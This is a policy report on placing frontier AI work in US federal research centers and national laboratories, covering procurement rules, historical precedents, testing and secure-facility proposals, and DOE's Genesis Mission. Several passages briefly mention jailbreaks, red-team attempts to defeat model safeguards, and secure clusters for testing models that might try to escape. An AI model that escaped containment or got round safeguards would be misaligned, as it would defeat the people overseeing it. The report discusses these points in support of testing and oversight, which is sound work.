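# Placing frontier AI development in US federal research centers and national laboratories

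## How federal research centers work, and what Los Alamos, Lincoln Laboratory and RAND show

A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is a laboratory or institute that a US federal agency funds and a contractor runs, often for decades. Los Alamos, which designed the first atomic bombs, is an FFRDC, as are 15 of the other 16 national laboratories of the US Department of Energy (DOE) and several policy institutes that have no laboratory. Since 2023, think tanks, former officials and AI researchers have proposed giving such centers a role in frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some want a center to build those models, while others want one to test and secure private companies' models or advise the government about them. The proposals often fail to distinguish between these jobs, although the rules for FFRDCs suit some of them much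 better than others.

### What the rules require

The rules are in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the code that governs federal purchasing, under *35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* (FFRDCs). An agency may use an FFRDC only to meet a special, long-term research or development need that neither its own staff nor existing contractors could meet as effectively. The head of the agency gives the approval, so the agency itself decides whether it has such a need.

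The agency then becomes the center's sponsor, which means it funds the center, manages the relationship and answers for how the government uses it. A contractor runs the center from day to day. The contractor can be a university or group of universities, another nonprofit, or an industrial firm that keeps the center as a separate unit. The Defense Department accepts only nonprofits, according to *FFRDCs—A Primer*, a guide from MITRE, a nonprofit that itself runs six centers. Nothing in the FAR would stop another department from hiring an AI company to run an AI center. But the company would have to show that the center was free of organizational conflicts of interest, which would be hard if the center's job was to judge the company's own models.

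Unlike ordinary contractors, a center gets access to government data, suppliers' confidential data, and federal employees and facilities. In return, it must act in the public interest, stay independent and disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor. The access is valuable for AI testing, but it covers only what the government and its suppliers hold. The clause granting this access does not require an AI company that is not a supplier to hand over a model.

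The sponsoring agreement lasts at most five years, and the agency can renew it for up to five years at a time. In practice, these relationships last much longer than one term. *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, a Congressional Research Service report (Gallo, 2026), gives the example of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which has operated under the same DOE contract since 1964. But before each renewal, the sponsor must review whether the need still exists and whether someone else could meet it. An AI center would have to requalify at least every five years, in a field that changes from month to month.

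Because the staff work for the contractor, many federal restrictions on pay and hiring do not apply to them. This was one reason for creating the arrangement, since the government could not attract the scientists it wanted on civil-service terms. *A History of the Department of Defense Federally Funded Research and Development* (1995), by the Office of Technology Assessment, then Congress's advisory office on technology, describes the resulting pay gap as intentional. The gap caused friction from early on, as federal employees worked on the same projects as center staff who earned far more.

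In return, a center may not compete with industry. The older FAR text states only that the government does not intend a center to use its privileged information or facilities to compete with private firms. The FAR Council's recent rewrite, *FAR Overhaul*, prohibits this outright. Every sponsoring agreement must also bar the center from competing with ordinary firms for federal contracts, except contracts to run an FFRDC. The contractor's parent organization can still compete in its other business. A center may work for agencies other than its sponsor, but only where the private sector does not offer the work. MITRE, which has an interest in saying so, treats the ban as the sharpest difference between an FFRDC and a commercial contractor, and the text of the rules supports that view.

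The ban is an advantage for an AI testing center because companies could show it unreleased models and security plans with some assurance that it would not become a rival. Defense centers already do something similar. The Office of Technology Assessment describes them as a way for the government to combine proprietary information from several competing firms.

A center that trained its own general-purpose model would be in a much more awkward position. It could provide the model to its sponsor, but offering it to the rest of the government would fall under the ban wherever a commercial model could do the same task. The rules also forbid quantity production unless Congress authorizes it, and they don't specify whether running a model for very large numbers of federal users would count. If the center also examined other developers' models, building its own would weaken the main reason companies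 have to trust it.

The wording of these rules is changing. Defense contracting officers have used the rewritten text since February 1, 2026, under the Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 35*. In June 2026, according to the National Law Review, the FAR Council issued four proposed rules to start writing the wider overhaul into the regulation. The original and rewritten texts both include the need test, the special access, the five-year terms and the limits on competition.

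### Size and types

Gallo counts 41 centers as of February 2026, sponsored or co-sponsored by 12 agencies. In fiscal 2024 they carried out over $31 billion of federally funded research and development, 17% of the federal total, up from 5% in fiscal 1953. Federal money covered 98.4% of their research spending in fiscal 2025, and businesses contributed only $257 million, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025*.

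DOE's 16 centers received about $21.3 billion in fiscal 2024, roughly two-thirds of the total for all federal research centers, based on adding up Gallo's figures for each center. Half of DOE's money goes to three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, which the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) oversees within DOE. The Defense Department's ten centers received $4.8 billion.

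The government sorts the centers into three types. The dollar figures below are again sums of Gallo's list.

| Type | Number | Federally funded research, fiscal 2024 | Work | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development laboratory | 26 | $27.1 billion | Develops and prototypes new technology and passes it on to industry | Los Alamos, Lincoln Laboratory |
| Systems engineering and integration center | 5 | $3.3 billion | Helps an agency choose, specify and test complex systems | MITRE's National Security Engineering Center |
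| Study and analysis center | 10 | $0.9 billion | Gives independent analysis and advice on policy | RAND's Project Air Force |

A center that built AI models would belong with the laboratories. Testing could fit there or with the systems engineering centers, which already check how systems perform. Advice belongs with the study centers and costs much less. The ten study centers together spend less than a quarter of what Los Alamos spends.

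### Los Alamos: building in secret

The Army opened Los Alamos in 1943 as the design laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the wartime program to build an atomic bomb. The University of California ran the laboratory under contract and hired and paid the scientists, while the Army guarded the site and controlled access. By July 1945 the laboratory had a bomb to test. The university held the contract alone until 2006. It is now one of three partners in Triad National Security, which won the contract in 2018.

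Los Alamos is the precedent for building frontier AI inside a closed government facility. It shows that a civilian contractor can run a secret, top-priority project very quickly. Los Alamos designed and assembled the weapons, but industrial contractors made the uranium and plutonium at Oak Ridge and Hanford, where most of the Manhattan Project's money went. An AI version would need a comparable arrangement for chips and electricity. There was also no atomic bomb industry in 1943. The government was the only possible customer and had no existing supplier.

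### Lincoln Laboratory: a prototype, then a handover

The Office of Technology Assessment dates Lincoln Laboratory to 1951 and notes the gap between it and its predecessor, the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which closed when World War II ended. Lincoln is often listed among laboratories founded during the war. Gallo lists it as one and says it was created to develop radar, but that description fits the Radiation Laboratory.

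MIT set up Lincoln to develop a defense against Soviet bombers for the Air Force. The result was SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment. Radar stations sent their readings over telephone lines to central computers, which combined them into a single picture of the sky and helped operators direct fighters toward intruders. Lincoln proved the idea with a working prototype on Cape Cod, built around Whirlwind, an experimental MIT computer. It then handed the work to others. IBM manufactured the computers for the full network, and in 1958 the Lincoln engineers who had been integrating the system moved to MITRE, a new nonprofit, to continue that work.

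Lincoln still operates on those terms. According to *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, MIT Lincoln Laboratory's own account of its status, it may not manufacture products, compete with industry or work for commercial companies. So Lincoln is a precedent for building a prototype to show that something works and then handing it over. In AI that could mean a prototype of a highly secure data center, or new methods for monitoring and testing models. Lincoln is a poor precedent for a laboratory that would train frontier models year after year and operate them for users. MITRE's early history offers a different precedent, a standing body of engineers who specify and check what other organizations build.

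MIT's decision to keep the laboratory but give up the systems work also fits a wider pattern. The Office of Technology Assessment reports that universities came to see classified work as at odds with open inquiry, and the centers gradually moved toward independent nonprofit status. Universities asked to host a classified AI center would probably be reluctant for the same reason.

### RAND: advice

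Sources disagree about when RAND began. The Office of Technology Assessment and Gallo give 1946, when the Army Air Forces set up Project RAND inside the Douglas Aircraft Company. MITRE gives 1947, the year the Air Force became a separate service, and names the Air Force as founder. RAND became an independent nonprofit corporation in 1948, partly because it was awkward for an aircraft manufacturer to house the people who advised the Air Force on which aircraft to buy. AI companies that advise the government on AI raise a similar problem.

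RAND's product was studies. In the 1950s, long-range planning studies by RAND and similar centers sometimes contradicted established military policy, which first brought them to public attention. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, staff on such work never exceeded 1% of all staff at the federal research centers. RAND did take on production work when it wrote computer programs for SAGE, but it soon spun that work off as a separate company, the System Development Corporation. Today RAND runs three study centers for the Defense Department, which together spent $157 million of federal research money in fiscal 2024, and one for the Department of Homeland Security.

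RAND's record suggests that the government can buy candid technical advice from people outside the civil service. It has no bearing on whether a federal center could build or secure a frontier model.

### The Defense Department's limits

Lincoln and RAND both grew up under military sponsors, but the Defense Department could not found either of them today. Gallo reports that Congress has barred new Defense Department FFRDCs in the defense spending act every year since 1993. A House committee repeated the ban in June 2026 in its draft for fiscal 2027 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The draft would bar the department from using the act's funds to establish a new organization as an FFRDC, add a separate center under a contractor that already runs one, or form a consortium of existing centers and other nonprofits. A separate standing statute requires only a report to Congress and a 60-day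 wait, so the yearly provision is the main obstacle. Congress could remove that obstacle by omitting the provision from the next act or adding an exception for AI.

AI work could still go to an existing defense center such as Lincoln or the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, but it would be subject to the second limit, a yearly cap on the technical staff time that the department can buy from its centers. The House bill sets the cap at about $3.03 billion, of which no more than $484 million can go to study centers. In 2018, defense officials told the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that the department wanted far more work from its centers than the cap allowed, and that some of it had to wait for later years. A large AI testing program at Lincoln would therefore displace other work unless its funding was exempt from the cap. Staff time funded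 through the two main intelligence budgets is exempt, and so is work for other agencies.

The same bill also bars a defense center from using fees or similar payments from the department to construct new buildings outside military installations, which would matter to anyone planning a computing site.

The bar and the cap do not apply to the other departments, including DOE and the Commerce Department. Commerce's National Institute of Standards and Technology already sponsors a small cybersecurity center, run by MITRE, which had $23.6 million of federally funded research in fiscal 2024.

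### The need test in a field that companies lead

Every sponsor still has to show a need that private firms cannot meet as effectively. This seems to get harder as industry catches up. More than 70 defense centers existed at some point between the start of the Second World War and 1991, with a peak of 43 in 1972, but only ten were left by 1995. Most of the others carried on as ordinary organizations without the special status. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, one cause was that universities began to teach the disciplines the centers had pioneered, which allowed for-profit firms to sell similar services.

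The Professional Services Council, the contractors' trade association, argues that the same has since happened in systems engineering, and that private firms there are now as good as the FFRDCs or better. It concedes that the centers' laboratories have facilities that contractors lack. The Defense Business Board, a panel of business leaders who advise the Pentagon, said in a 2016 report quoted by Gallo that for-profit firms could by then provide most of the technical services once available only from an FFRDC. But the board found that there were often still sound reasons to use a center, naming avoiding conflicts of interest, access to companies' confidential information, and historical knowledge.

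Conflicts of interest and confidentiality are separate issues from engineering skill. The most skilled company for a job can still serve the government's purposes less effectively because it has a stake in the answer.

Independent testing of AI models fits that reasoning well. The companies know their own models best, but a company that certifies its own product has a conflict of interest, as RAND did at Douglas Aircraft. A sponsor would also have to explain why it could not hire existing outside evaluators. It would have a good answer in at least two situations. One is a test that needs classified knowledge, such as judging whether a model's advice on a nuclear weapon design is correct. The other is a test that requires rival companies to entrust the same examiner with their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Providing advice is easier still, because existing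 study centers can take on AI questions that fall within their missions.

Los Alamos and Lincoln would have passed the need test easily, because no company sold atomic bombs or continental air-defense networks. Building general-purpose AI models would be harder to justify, because companies already sell them and have the specialized staff and computers to build them. A sponsor would have to define its need more narrowly. A model trained on classified data might qualify, as might research on dangerous behavior that companies have little commercial reason to pursue, but it isn't clear that either would require a government laboratory to match the best commercial models.

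Some people go further and argue that no private company should control the most powerful systems. They may be right, but the FAR's test concerns only who can do the work effectively. An agency head determined to go ahead could stretch the test to cover this argument, perhaps by treating public control as part of the need. An act of Congress that ordered the center's creation and defined what it could build, and for whom, would be a safer legal basis.

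## What has been proposed: testing centers, secure facilities and a government AI project

The proposals range from hiring existing centers to test AI to moving all work on the most powerful models into one government project. Testing plans generally specify a host and a budget, while most plans for building frontier models specify neither. Only testing plans would give an FFRDC the main job.

### Testing and advice

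The smallest proposed step would use existing centers. In 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit that publishes policy proposals, released a plan tied to Executive Order 14409. Under the plan, the Defense Department would designate FFRDCs as third-party assessors for frontier AI evaluation. The candidates include Lincoln Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute, MITRE's National Security Engineering Center and a computing center at the Institute for Defense Analyses. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would publish criteria for which organizations qualify as "trusted partners." Because the plan requires no new centers, Congress's ban on new defense FFRDCs would not affect it, but the yearly cap on staff time would still apply.

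The most detailed plan for a new center is the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, written after the White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. The Commerce Department would sponsor the laboratory as its second FFRDC, and a nonprofit or university would probably run it. Staff would study how existing models behave, develop tests that predict performance on real tasks, and look for security flaws such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). They would also work on international standards and advise Commerce on which models and chips need export controls.

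The laboratory might train small models for experiments, but it would not train frontier ones. The Federation puts the cost of creating an industry-scale model at tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, while the computing needed to test others' models costs millions a year.

A small version of the plan would have dozens of researchers and support staff and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year, about as much as the cybersecurity center that Commerce already sponsors. It could not cover everything on the list, but it would start sooner and show whether the idea works. The Federation gives no budget for the full version, but compares it to the Software Engineering Institute, which has roughly 700 staff and spends about $130 million a year. That is only about $186,000 per employee for all costs, including computing. According to the Federation, AI companies frequently pay new PhDs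 twice the cap on most federal salaries, so the same $130 million would support a much smaller staff of AI researchers.

To found the laboratory, Commerce would have to:

1. Pass the need test, and show that the government has enough expertise of its own to judge the work. The Federation expects that expertise to come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the NIST office that tests AI models.
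2. Publish at least three notices over 90 days, in the Federal Register and on the government's contracting website, describing the planned center and asking for comments.
3. Submit the plan for review by the Office of Federal Procurement Policy, part of the White House budget office.
4. Choose a contractor and sign the sponsoring agreement.
5. Arrange steady funding, which may need continuing support from Congress's appropriations committees.

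The need test could be harder to pass than the Federation suggests. The Federation argues that existing centers have other missions: the Software Engineering Institute serves the Defense Department, the cybersecurity center does not evaluate models in general, and Los Alamos and Lawrence Berkeley mainly use AI to speed up science. But this does not rule out private evaluators, and the Federation concedes that much of the laboratory's security testing would not need classified information, which weakens the case against using them.

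It takes about a year and a half to go from announcing a new federal research center to awarding the contract to run it. Commerce announced its cybersecurity center on April 22, 2013, and awarded MITRE the contract on September 24, 2014, 17 months later. The Department of Homeland Security announced a new systems engineering center in April 2008 and chose MITRE to run it in 2009. MITRE already ran other centers in both cases. The 17 months also don't include the time needed to finish staffing the center or any time spent persuading Congress to pay for it. An AI laboratory announced today would probably not produce much before the second half of 2028.

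Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, have proposed a law that would force companies to hand over their models, which neither of the Federation's plans would do. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would give DOE 90 days to set up a testing program for every AI system trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, give DOE their code, training data and model weights. A developer that refused could not release the model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

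DOE would run classified tests, including attempts by expert teams to defeat a model's safeguards, and give each developer a report. Within 360 days, it would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. The program would also have to draw up options for managing superintelligent AI, including nationalization. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The bill names no laboratory and authorizes no money. DOE would presumably turn to its national laboratories, since the weapons laboratories already have staff cleared for nuclear secrets. A company that found a more efficient way to train could stay under the 10^26 threshold with a model as capable as those above it, and DOE could change the threshold only if Congress passed a resolution approving the new definition.

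Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill on September 29, 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee the same day. The bill tracker LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists no later action. Unless Congress passes the bill before its session ends in early January 2027, the senators will have to introduce it again. A year after introducing it, they were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on an AI bill of theirs, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, though that may be a different bill, since they have sponsored several together. Maria Cantwell, the committee's top Democrat, released her own framework in October that also includes a federal role in testing, as Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reported.

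### Secure facilities

Anyone who tests a model by examining its weights needs a secure place to store them, because whoever steals the weights has the model. Two proposals would have the government build such a facility.

The earlier memo, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, dates from a time when CAISI had about $10 million a year. It proposes enlarging CAISI into "CAISI+," with 80 to 150 technical staff, at a cost of $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run. CAISI+ would test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, do its own safety research and warn the president directly of severe threats. It would be an alternative to an FFRDC because it would remain a government office and recruit under special federal hiring rules, although the Federation's other memo treats a bigger CAISI and a new FFRDC as complementary.

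Its core would be a computing cluster with an air gap, meaning no connection to outside networks. The memo sets the security target at SL-5, the highest of five levels defined by RAND. SL-5 requires defenses that can hold off the most capable states. The memo cites an estimate that 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough for testing, far fewer than the 16,000 Meta used to train its Llama 3.1 model. CAISI+ would run less sensitive tests on computers at DOE's national laboratories. It would also borrow classified DOE facilities during its first six months, while it planned its own.

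According to the memo, if the secure cluster isn't built in time, CAISI+ could not hold companies' weights without an unacceptable risk of theft, which would severely limit its testing. The plan called for full operation by early 2027. But in 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, was still asking Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, which suggests that the money had not come.

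The Institute for Progress also wants a secure cluster, for a wider set of uses. Under its plan, the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, CAISI and "relevant FFRDCs such as RAND" would agree on guidelines for protecting weights, then build a prototype at SL-4 or SL-5 in a government facility. The government could use the cluster for its own sensitive work and to test models that might try to escape. Companies would still build the models, but in an emergency they could move their most sensitive weights to the cluster. Later, larger versions could run models that find and fix flaws in critical infrastructure.

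RAND's role fits its record as an adviser, since it has already written guidelines for data centers at both security levels. The Institute for Progress does not say who would operate the facility. It cites RAND's estimates that a proof of concept would cost $37–50 million and an enterprise-scale center $277–345 million. Even the low estimate for the enterprise-scale center is slightly more than the whole setup budget for CAISI+, though the two plans may assume facilities of different sizes.

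The Institute suggests that AI companies, chipmakers or cloud providers donate the hardware for the pilot to save money. That would create a conflict of interest if the same facility later evaluated the donors' models. The sponsor could reduce this problem by using the donated machines only to develop security methods and buying its own for testing.

### Building models

Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, called for a government project in Politico in May 2023. He gave the details a week later in the foundation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). Companies would sort their work by risk and could carry on with low-risk products as before. For medium-risk work, such as models somewhat stronger than GPT-4, they would have to disclose their plans, accept safety tests and audits, and keep the weights private. The riskiest training runs could take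 place only in air-gapped, government-owned data centers, where company researchers would work under official oversight, both on their own projects and on a shared plan for the most powerful models.

Hammond suggests that DOE's Artificial Intelligence and Technology Office oversee the data centers, with NIST as an alternative host for the project. He does not name a laboratory. As at the national laboratories, the government would own the site and outsiders would do the work, but here the outsiders would be competing companies. The government would also train models for its own use and let academics study large models from the inside.

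Hammond wanted the government to train models too expensive for any company to justify, so that researchers could find out what such models do, including dangerous things, years before companies built them. He thought several billion dollars would be enough, which was plausible in 2023, when the highest estimate he cites for training GPT-4 was $200 million. That budget is no longer plausible. The Institute for Progress cites a projection that a single training run could need 4 to 14 gigawatts of electricity by 2030, and data centers of that size cost far more than several billion dollars. To study future models that early, the government would have to outspend the companies or use their facilities.

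Charles Jennings went further in his own Politico essay that year. He argued that the US needed "to nationalize key parts of AI" and proposed a Humane AI Commission loosely modeled on the Atomic Energy Commission, according to *What AI nationalization could really look like*. The Atomic Energy Commission both regulated nuclear power and owned Los Alamos and the other nuclear laboratories, so the model leaves unclear whether the new commission would own laboratories or only regulate AI, which would not require one.

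In 2024 the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research group at Vanderbilt University, argued for "public AI" on national security grounds in *The National Security Case for Public AI*. According to the definition quoted in Lockwood's notes on the paper, the term covers two policies. One is public ownership and operation of parts of the AI industry's base, such as cloud computing, data and model development. The other is regulation of private AI companies like utilities.

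In *A critique of the call for public AI*, supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood (2024) replied that the Vanderbilt paper had overlooked the obvious way to do the first. He points out that DOE and the National Science Foundation have funded national computing facilities for decades, with contractors running the laboratories and firms such as IBM building the machines. He adds that much AI software is already open to everyone, including PyTorch, which developers use to train large models. This makes public AI look more practical than it does in a debate about defense contracting. But the examples are of buying and operating supercomputers, and a laboratory can be good at that without having the people to train a leading model.

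Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, argue that the government should take over the two companies if investors abandon them. Nationalization would give the government the staff and models that a new laboratory would lack, but also a stake in how those models scored on federal tests.

Other writing on a government project emphasizes competition with China more. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across nearly all intellectual work. The commission did not specify a laboratory for the program. Chessen and Martell (2025) accept the goal but think the Manhattan Project is too narrow a model. They prefer the Apollo program, which they describe as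 an effort by the whole of society.

In the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He is often cited alongside these proposals, though his best-known claim is this prediction rather than a proposal.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes ways to make such a project safer, without taking a position on whether it would be wise. Under the proposal, Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts with the power to block major steps. Before starting a training run, using a new model internally or giving it more access, the staff would have to present evidence that the step was safe, and a supermajority of the board would have to agree. Any member of the technical staff could trigger a short halt to training, but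 longer halts would need more senior approval. The president could also order a stop.

One advantage of centralizing, in this account, is that a single project could set one standard for when to pause, without the risk that a less careful American company would overtake it. Foreign rivals would still exert pressure. The design assumes that contractors would do some of the work and extends dissent channels and whistleblower protection to them. It could therefore fit an FFRDC, though the board would need powers that the ordinary sponsoring agreement does not provide.

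### How likely is a government project?

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a forecasting workshop on whether the government would build a system like this first. Of the 26 people invited, six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy took part in a three-hour online session. They first made estimates on their own. They then saw data on 35 past American technologies and one another's reasoning, discussed their disagreements and made final estimates.

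They were forecasting "AIR-10," an AI system that makes leading teams' research on AI algorithms go ten times faster. In principle, one could test for it by giving some teams ten weeks without any AI released after 2022 and others one week with the new system, then having judges compare the results blind. A project counted as government-led only if the government decided when training started and stopped and acquired the finished model. Strict regulation would not count, nor would taking over a model after a company had finished it.

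The question was conditional. Participants had to assume that someone in the US would develop the first AIR-10 by the end of 2035, and then estimate the chance that a government-led project would do it. Their average answer was 34%, which they divided among five forms:

| Form of government-led project | Probability |
|---|---|
| Consortium of two or more laboratories, public or private | 14% |
| Contract with a single company | 9% |
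| Government laboratory from start to finish | 4% |
| Company nationalized partway through | 4% |
| Company legally compelled to build the system | 3% |

The 4% chance given to a government laboratory covers both the contractor-run national laboratories, such as Livermore, and any company that the government nationalizes before the project begins. The chance for an existing national laboratory working alone is therefore lower still. Four participants said the main reason for the low estimate was that government laboratories are far behind industry in computing and especially in talent. A national laboratory could still take part in a consortium, which participants favored because it would let the government draw on several companies without choosing one over the others.

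The estimates were very uncertain, with an average 90% range of 11% to 61%. Experts averaged 40% and forecasters 28%, and discussion barely narrowed the gap, as people's first estimates strongly predicted their last ones. A simple model based on the historical data, which gave equal weight to all five categories of technology, put the chance higher, at 59%. Governments led 78% of the very expensive projects in the set but only 23% of the past AI advances. Participants evidently thought AI was less likely to follow the older pattern.

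A forecast like this can show what a small, well-informed group expected and which forms of project they found more plausible. It is weak evidence for the exact figure of 34% and no evidence on whether a government project would be a good idea. It may also be out of date. Four participants argued that if AIR-10 came within a few years, the government would probably be too slow to build it first. The Institute for Progress reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic now expect to automate AI research fully by 2028. If they are right, a center started now would barely have opened by then.

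## What the Energy Department has done: from FASST to the Genesis Mission

While others proposed new centers, DOE started two AI programs in the laboratories it already had. The first, Frontiers in AI for Science, Security and Technology (FASST), never received the funding it was designed around. The second, the Genesis Mission, has hundreds of projects and a large AI model in development, but a private company is training the model.

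### FASST, 2024

DOE announced FASST in May 2024 and published a roadmap that July. The department and its 17 laboratories would "build the world's most powerful integrated scientific AI systems," according to its *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Under the four-part plan, DOE would prepare its scientific data for training AI, build a new generation of AI supercomputers, develop models on them, and apply those models to problems such as battery materials, fusion and the power grid. It also planned to use these resources to study how large AI systems behave and to make them safer, which is closer to the testing role others have proposed for federal centers.

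Senators Joe Manchin, an independent, and Lisa Murkowski, a Republican, introduced a bill to support FASST six days before the roadmap came out. Utility Dive reported that their Department of Energy AI Act set a budget of $2.4 billion a year for five years. It also called for a network of AI research clusters at existing DOE sites and a program to evaluate AI's security risks. Manchin argued that using the existing laboratories would be faster and cheaper than starting from scratch.

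The bill lapsed when Congress ended its session in January 2025 without passing it. FASST still had no funding of its own in November 2024, when DOE was asking the public how to carry it out. The program ended after the Biden administration left office.

In a 2024 essay, *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa*, Daniel Poneman, deputy energy secretary from 2009 to 2014, argued that DOE should have a central role in AI. He doubted that a new Manhattan Project would work, because private companies already hold most of the intellectual property in AI and make most of the investment. But he thought the institutions DOE inherited from the original project would be useful. Contractors run its laboratories under federal supervision, and it has protected nuclear secrets for nearly 80 years. DOE also had three of the world's fastest supercomputers and expertise in electricity supply,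 which Poneman thought might be the tightest limit on AI.

His best example is Idaho National Laboratory, which helps competing companies develop nuclear reactors. It signs strict confidentiality agreements and separates the teams of scientists who work with different companies. A laboratory could test rival AI companies' models in the same way. His case for having laboratories build models is weaker, as he partly concedes, because DOE has traditionally developed supercomputers in six-year cycles, while Nvidia and AMD now plan new AI chips every year.

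### The Genesis Mission

President Trump created the Genesis Mission with Executive Order 14363 on November 24, 2025. Its goal is to double the productivity of American research within ten years. It keeps FASST's main elements, including the 17 laboratories, their data and new supercomputers, but relies much more on companies.

The program's core is a shared computing platform. The Department of Energy's slide presentation *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* describes two main parts besides the work that NNSA funds. The American Science Cloud is meant to give researchers a single point of access to the laboratories' supercomputers, data and commercial cloud services. The Transformational AI Models Consortium develops shared software for preparing data, building AI agents and evaluating models, and one of its teams works on safety and security. The laboratories are also developing their own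 specialized models for fusion, for imaging with light and neutrons, and for the power grid.

DOE offered $293 million to teams working on a list of scientific and technical challenges. A small team could get $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months to try out an idea, and a large one could get $6 million to $15 million over three years. DOE had chosen 297 projects by October 2026, when it announced 12 more large awards worth $159 million (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards*, Department of Energy, 2026). Universities lead at least half of those 12. One project will simulate a fusion device, another will enlarge a database of RNA structures fivefold, and a third will use AI to run particle accelerators. These projects use AI to do science and would not build or test a general-purpose frontier model.

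Every large team had to include a private partner. In October, 11 companies also pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the program (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*). Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google also contributed. These pledges cannot be used to pay scientists' salaries, and their value depends on what the companies charge for their own products.

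Congress has offered less than the White House wanted. Both chambers rejected a request for $1.2 billion for DOE's AI and quantum office in fiscal 2027, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). A Senate draft would allow up to about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three DOE offices, roughly a fifth of the yearly budget in the FASST bill. Darío Gil, the DOE under secretary who directs Genesis, told Wilkinson that a lack of funding limits what the program can achieve.

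Some of the money may come at the expense of other research. In July 2026 federal agencies committed more than $5 billion to Genesis (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). The same day, the White House's top science official said overall federal research funding would fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). Gil has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis, including in an interview for Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026).

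The worry is reasonable, because an agency with a shrinking budget can expand one program only by spending less on something else. But the $5 billion total does not measure how much other research has lost. Moving money from a physics experiment to an AI team cuts physics research, but putting a fusion project under Genesis takes nothing from fusion research if DOE would have funded the project anyway.

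### Genesis-Science-1: who does what

The program's most ambitious model is Genesis-Science-1, which DOE and Arcee AI, a San Francisco company founded in 2023, announced on July 22, 2026. It is meant to handle long scientific computing jobs, such as updating old simulation code or deciding what to do with a simulation that stopped halfway. It will have about a trillion weights, which Arcee plans to publish for anyone to download. Arcee's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026) describes the division of labor.

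| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Obtain the computing | Arcee |
| Supply scientific data, software and records of past work | National laboratories and outside contributors |
| Curate the training data | Arcee |
| Define research tasks and design evaluations | Laboratory scientists and engineers |
| Train the model | Arcee |
| Conduct the evaluations and release the model | Arcee |
| Judge whether the scientific results are sound | Laboratory scientists and engineers |

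DOE reviews the laboratories' material before releasing it to the program. Arcee then uses it to build "workbenches," practice environments that reproduce a real research job, including its code, data, conflicting logs and failed attempts. To succeed, the model has to take the job from plan to report, recover when a tool fails, change its approach when the evidence changes, and leave a record that another researcher can check. People still approve any decision about safety, security, publication or the use of resources.

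The laboratories can offer AI companies training material that would be hard to find elsewhere, such as failed runs and unfinished simulations, which rarely appear in published papers. They also have experts who can tell when a plausible answer is wrong. DOE wants more such training material from universities, companies and other institutions, and Argonne National Laboratory hosts the application website. In the first round, applications to supply basic training data closed on August 14, and selected organizations had to deliver the data by August 28, according to the Department of Energy (2026).

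Open weights let the laboratories run the model on their own computers, adapt it to a particular field and keep the same version for years. The Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* notes that each institution must still set up its own access controls and audits.

Arcee promised in July to release the model "later this year" but had not announced a release by early December. Its home page, *Building Open Intelligence*, lists its older Trinity models as available and Genesis-Science-1 only as an announcement. It is therefore too early to say whether the arrangement produces a good model.

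Reflection AI, another developer of open-weight models, will provide models to the national laboratories under a similar arrangement with DOE, according to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026).

Arcee is small compared with the leading AI companies. Dina (2026) reported in *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation* that all the models it built in 2025 cost about $20 million, including salaries and computing. DOE probably brought in Arcee to do the training because it wanted a model within months and Arcee's team had recently trained large language models from start to finish. Money alone does not explain the decision, since the national laboratories spend far more than $20 million every year. The partnership also avoids a conflict with the rule that federal research centers may not compete with industry.

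When DOE wanted a large language model for its own scientists, it had the laboratories supply data and judge results. This does not prove that they could not train such a model themselves. Their experience with this model would help them test other companies' models, but DOE has a stake in the success of Genesis-Science-1, so it is not an independent judge of it.

### Could a laboratory train a frontier model?

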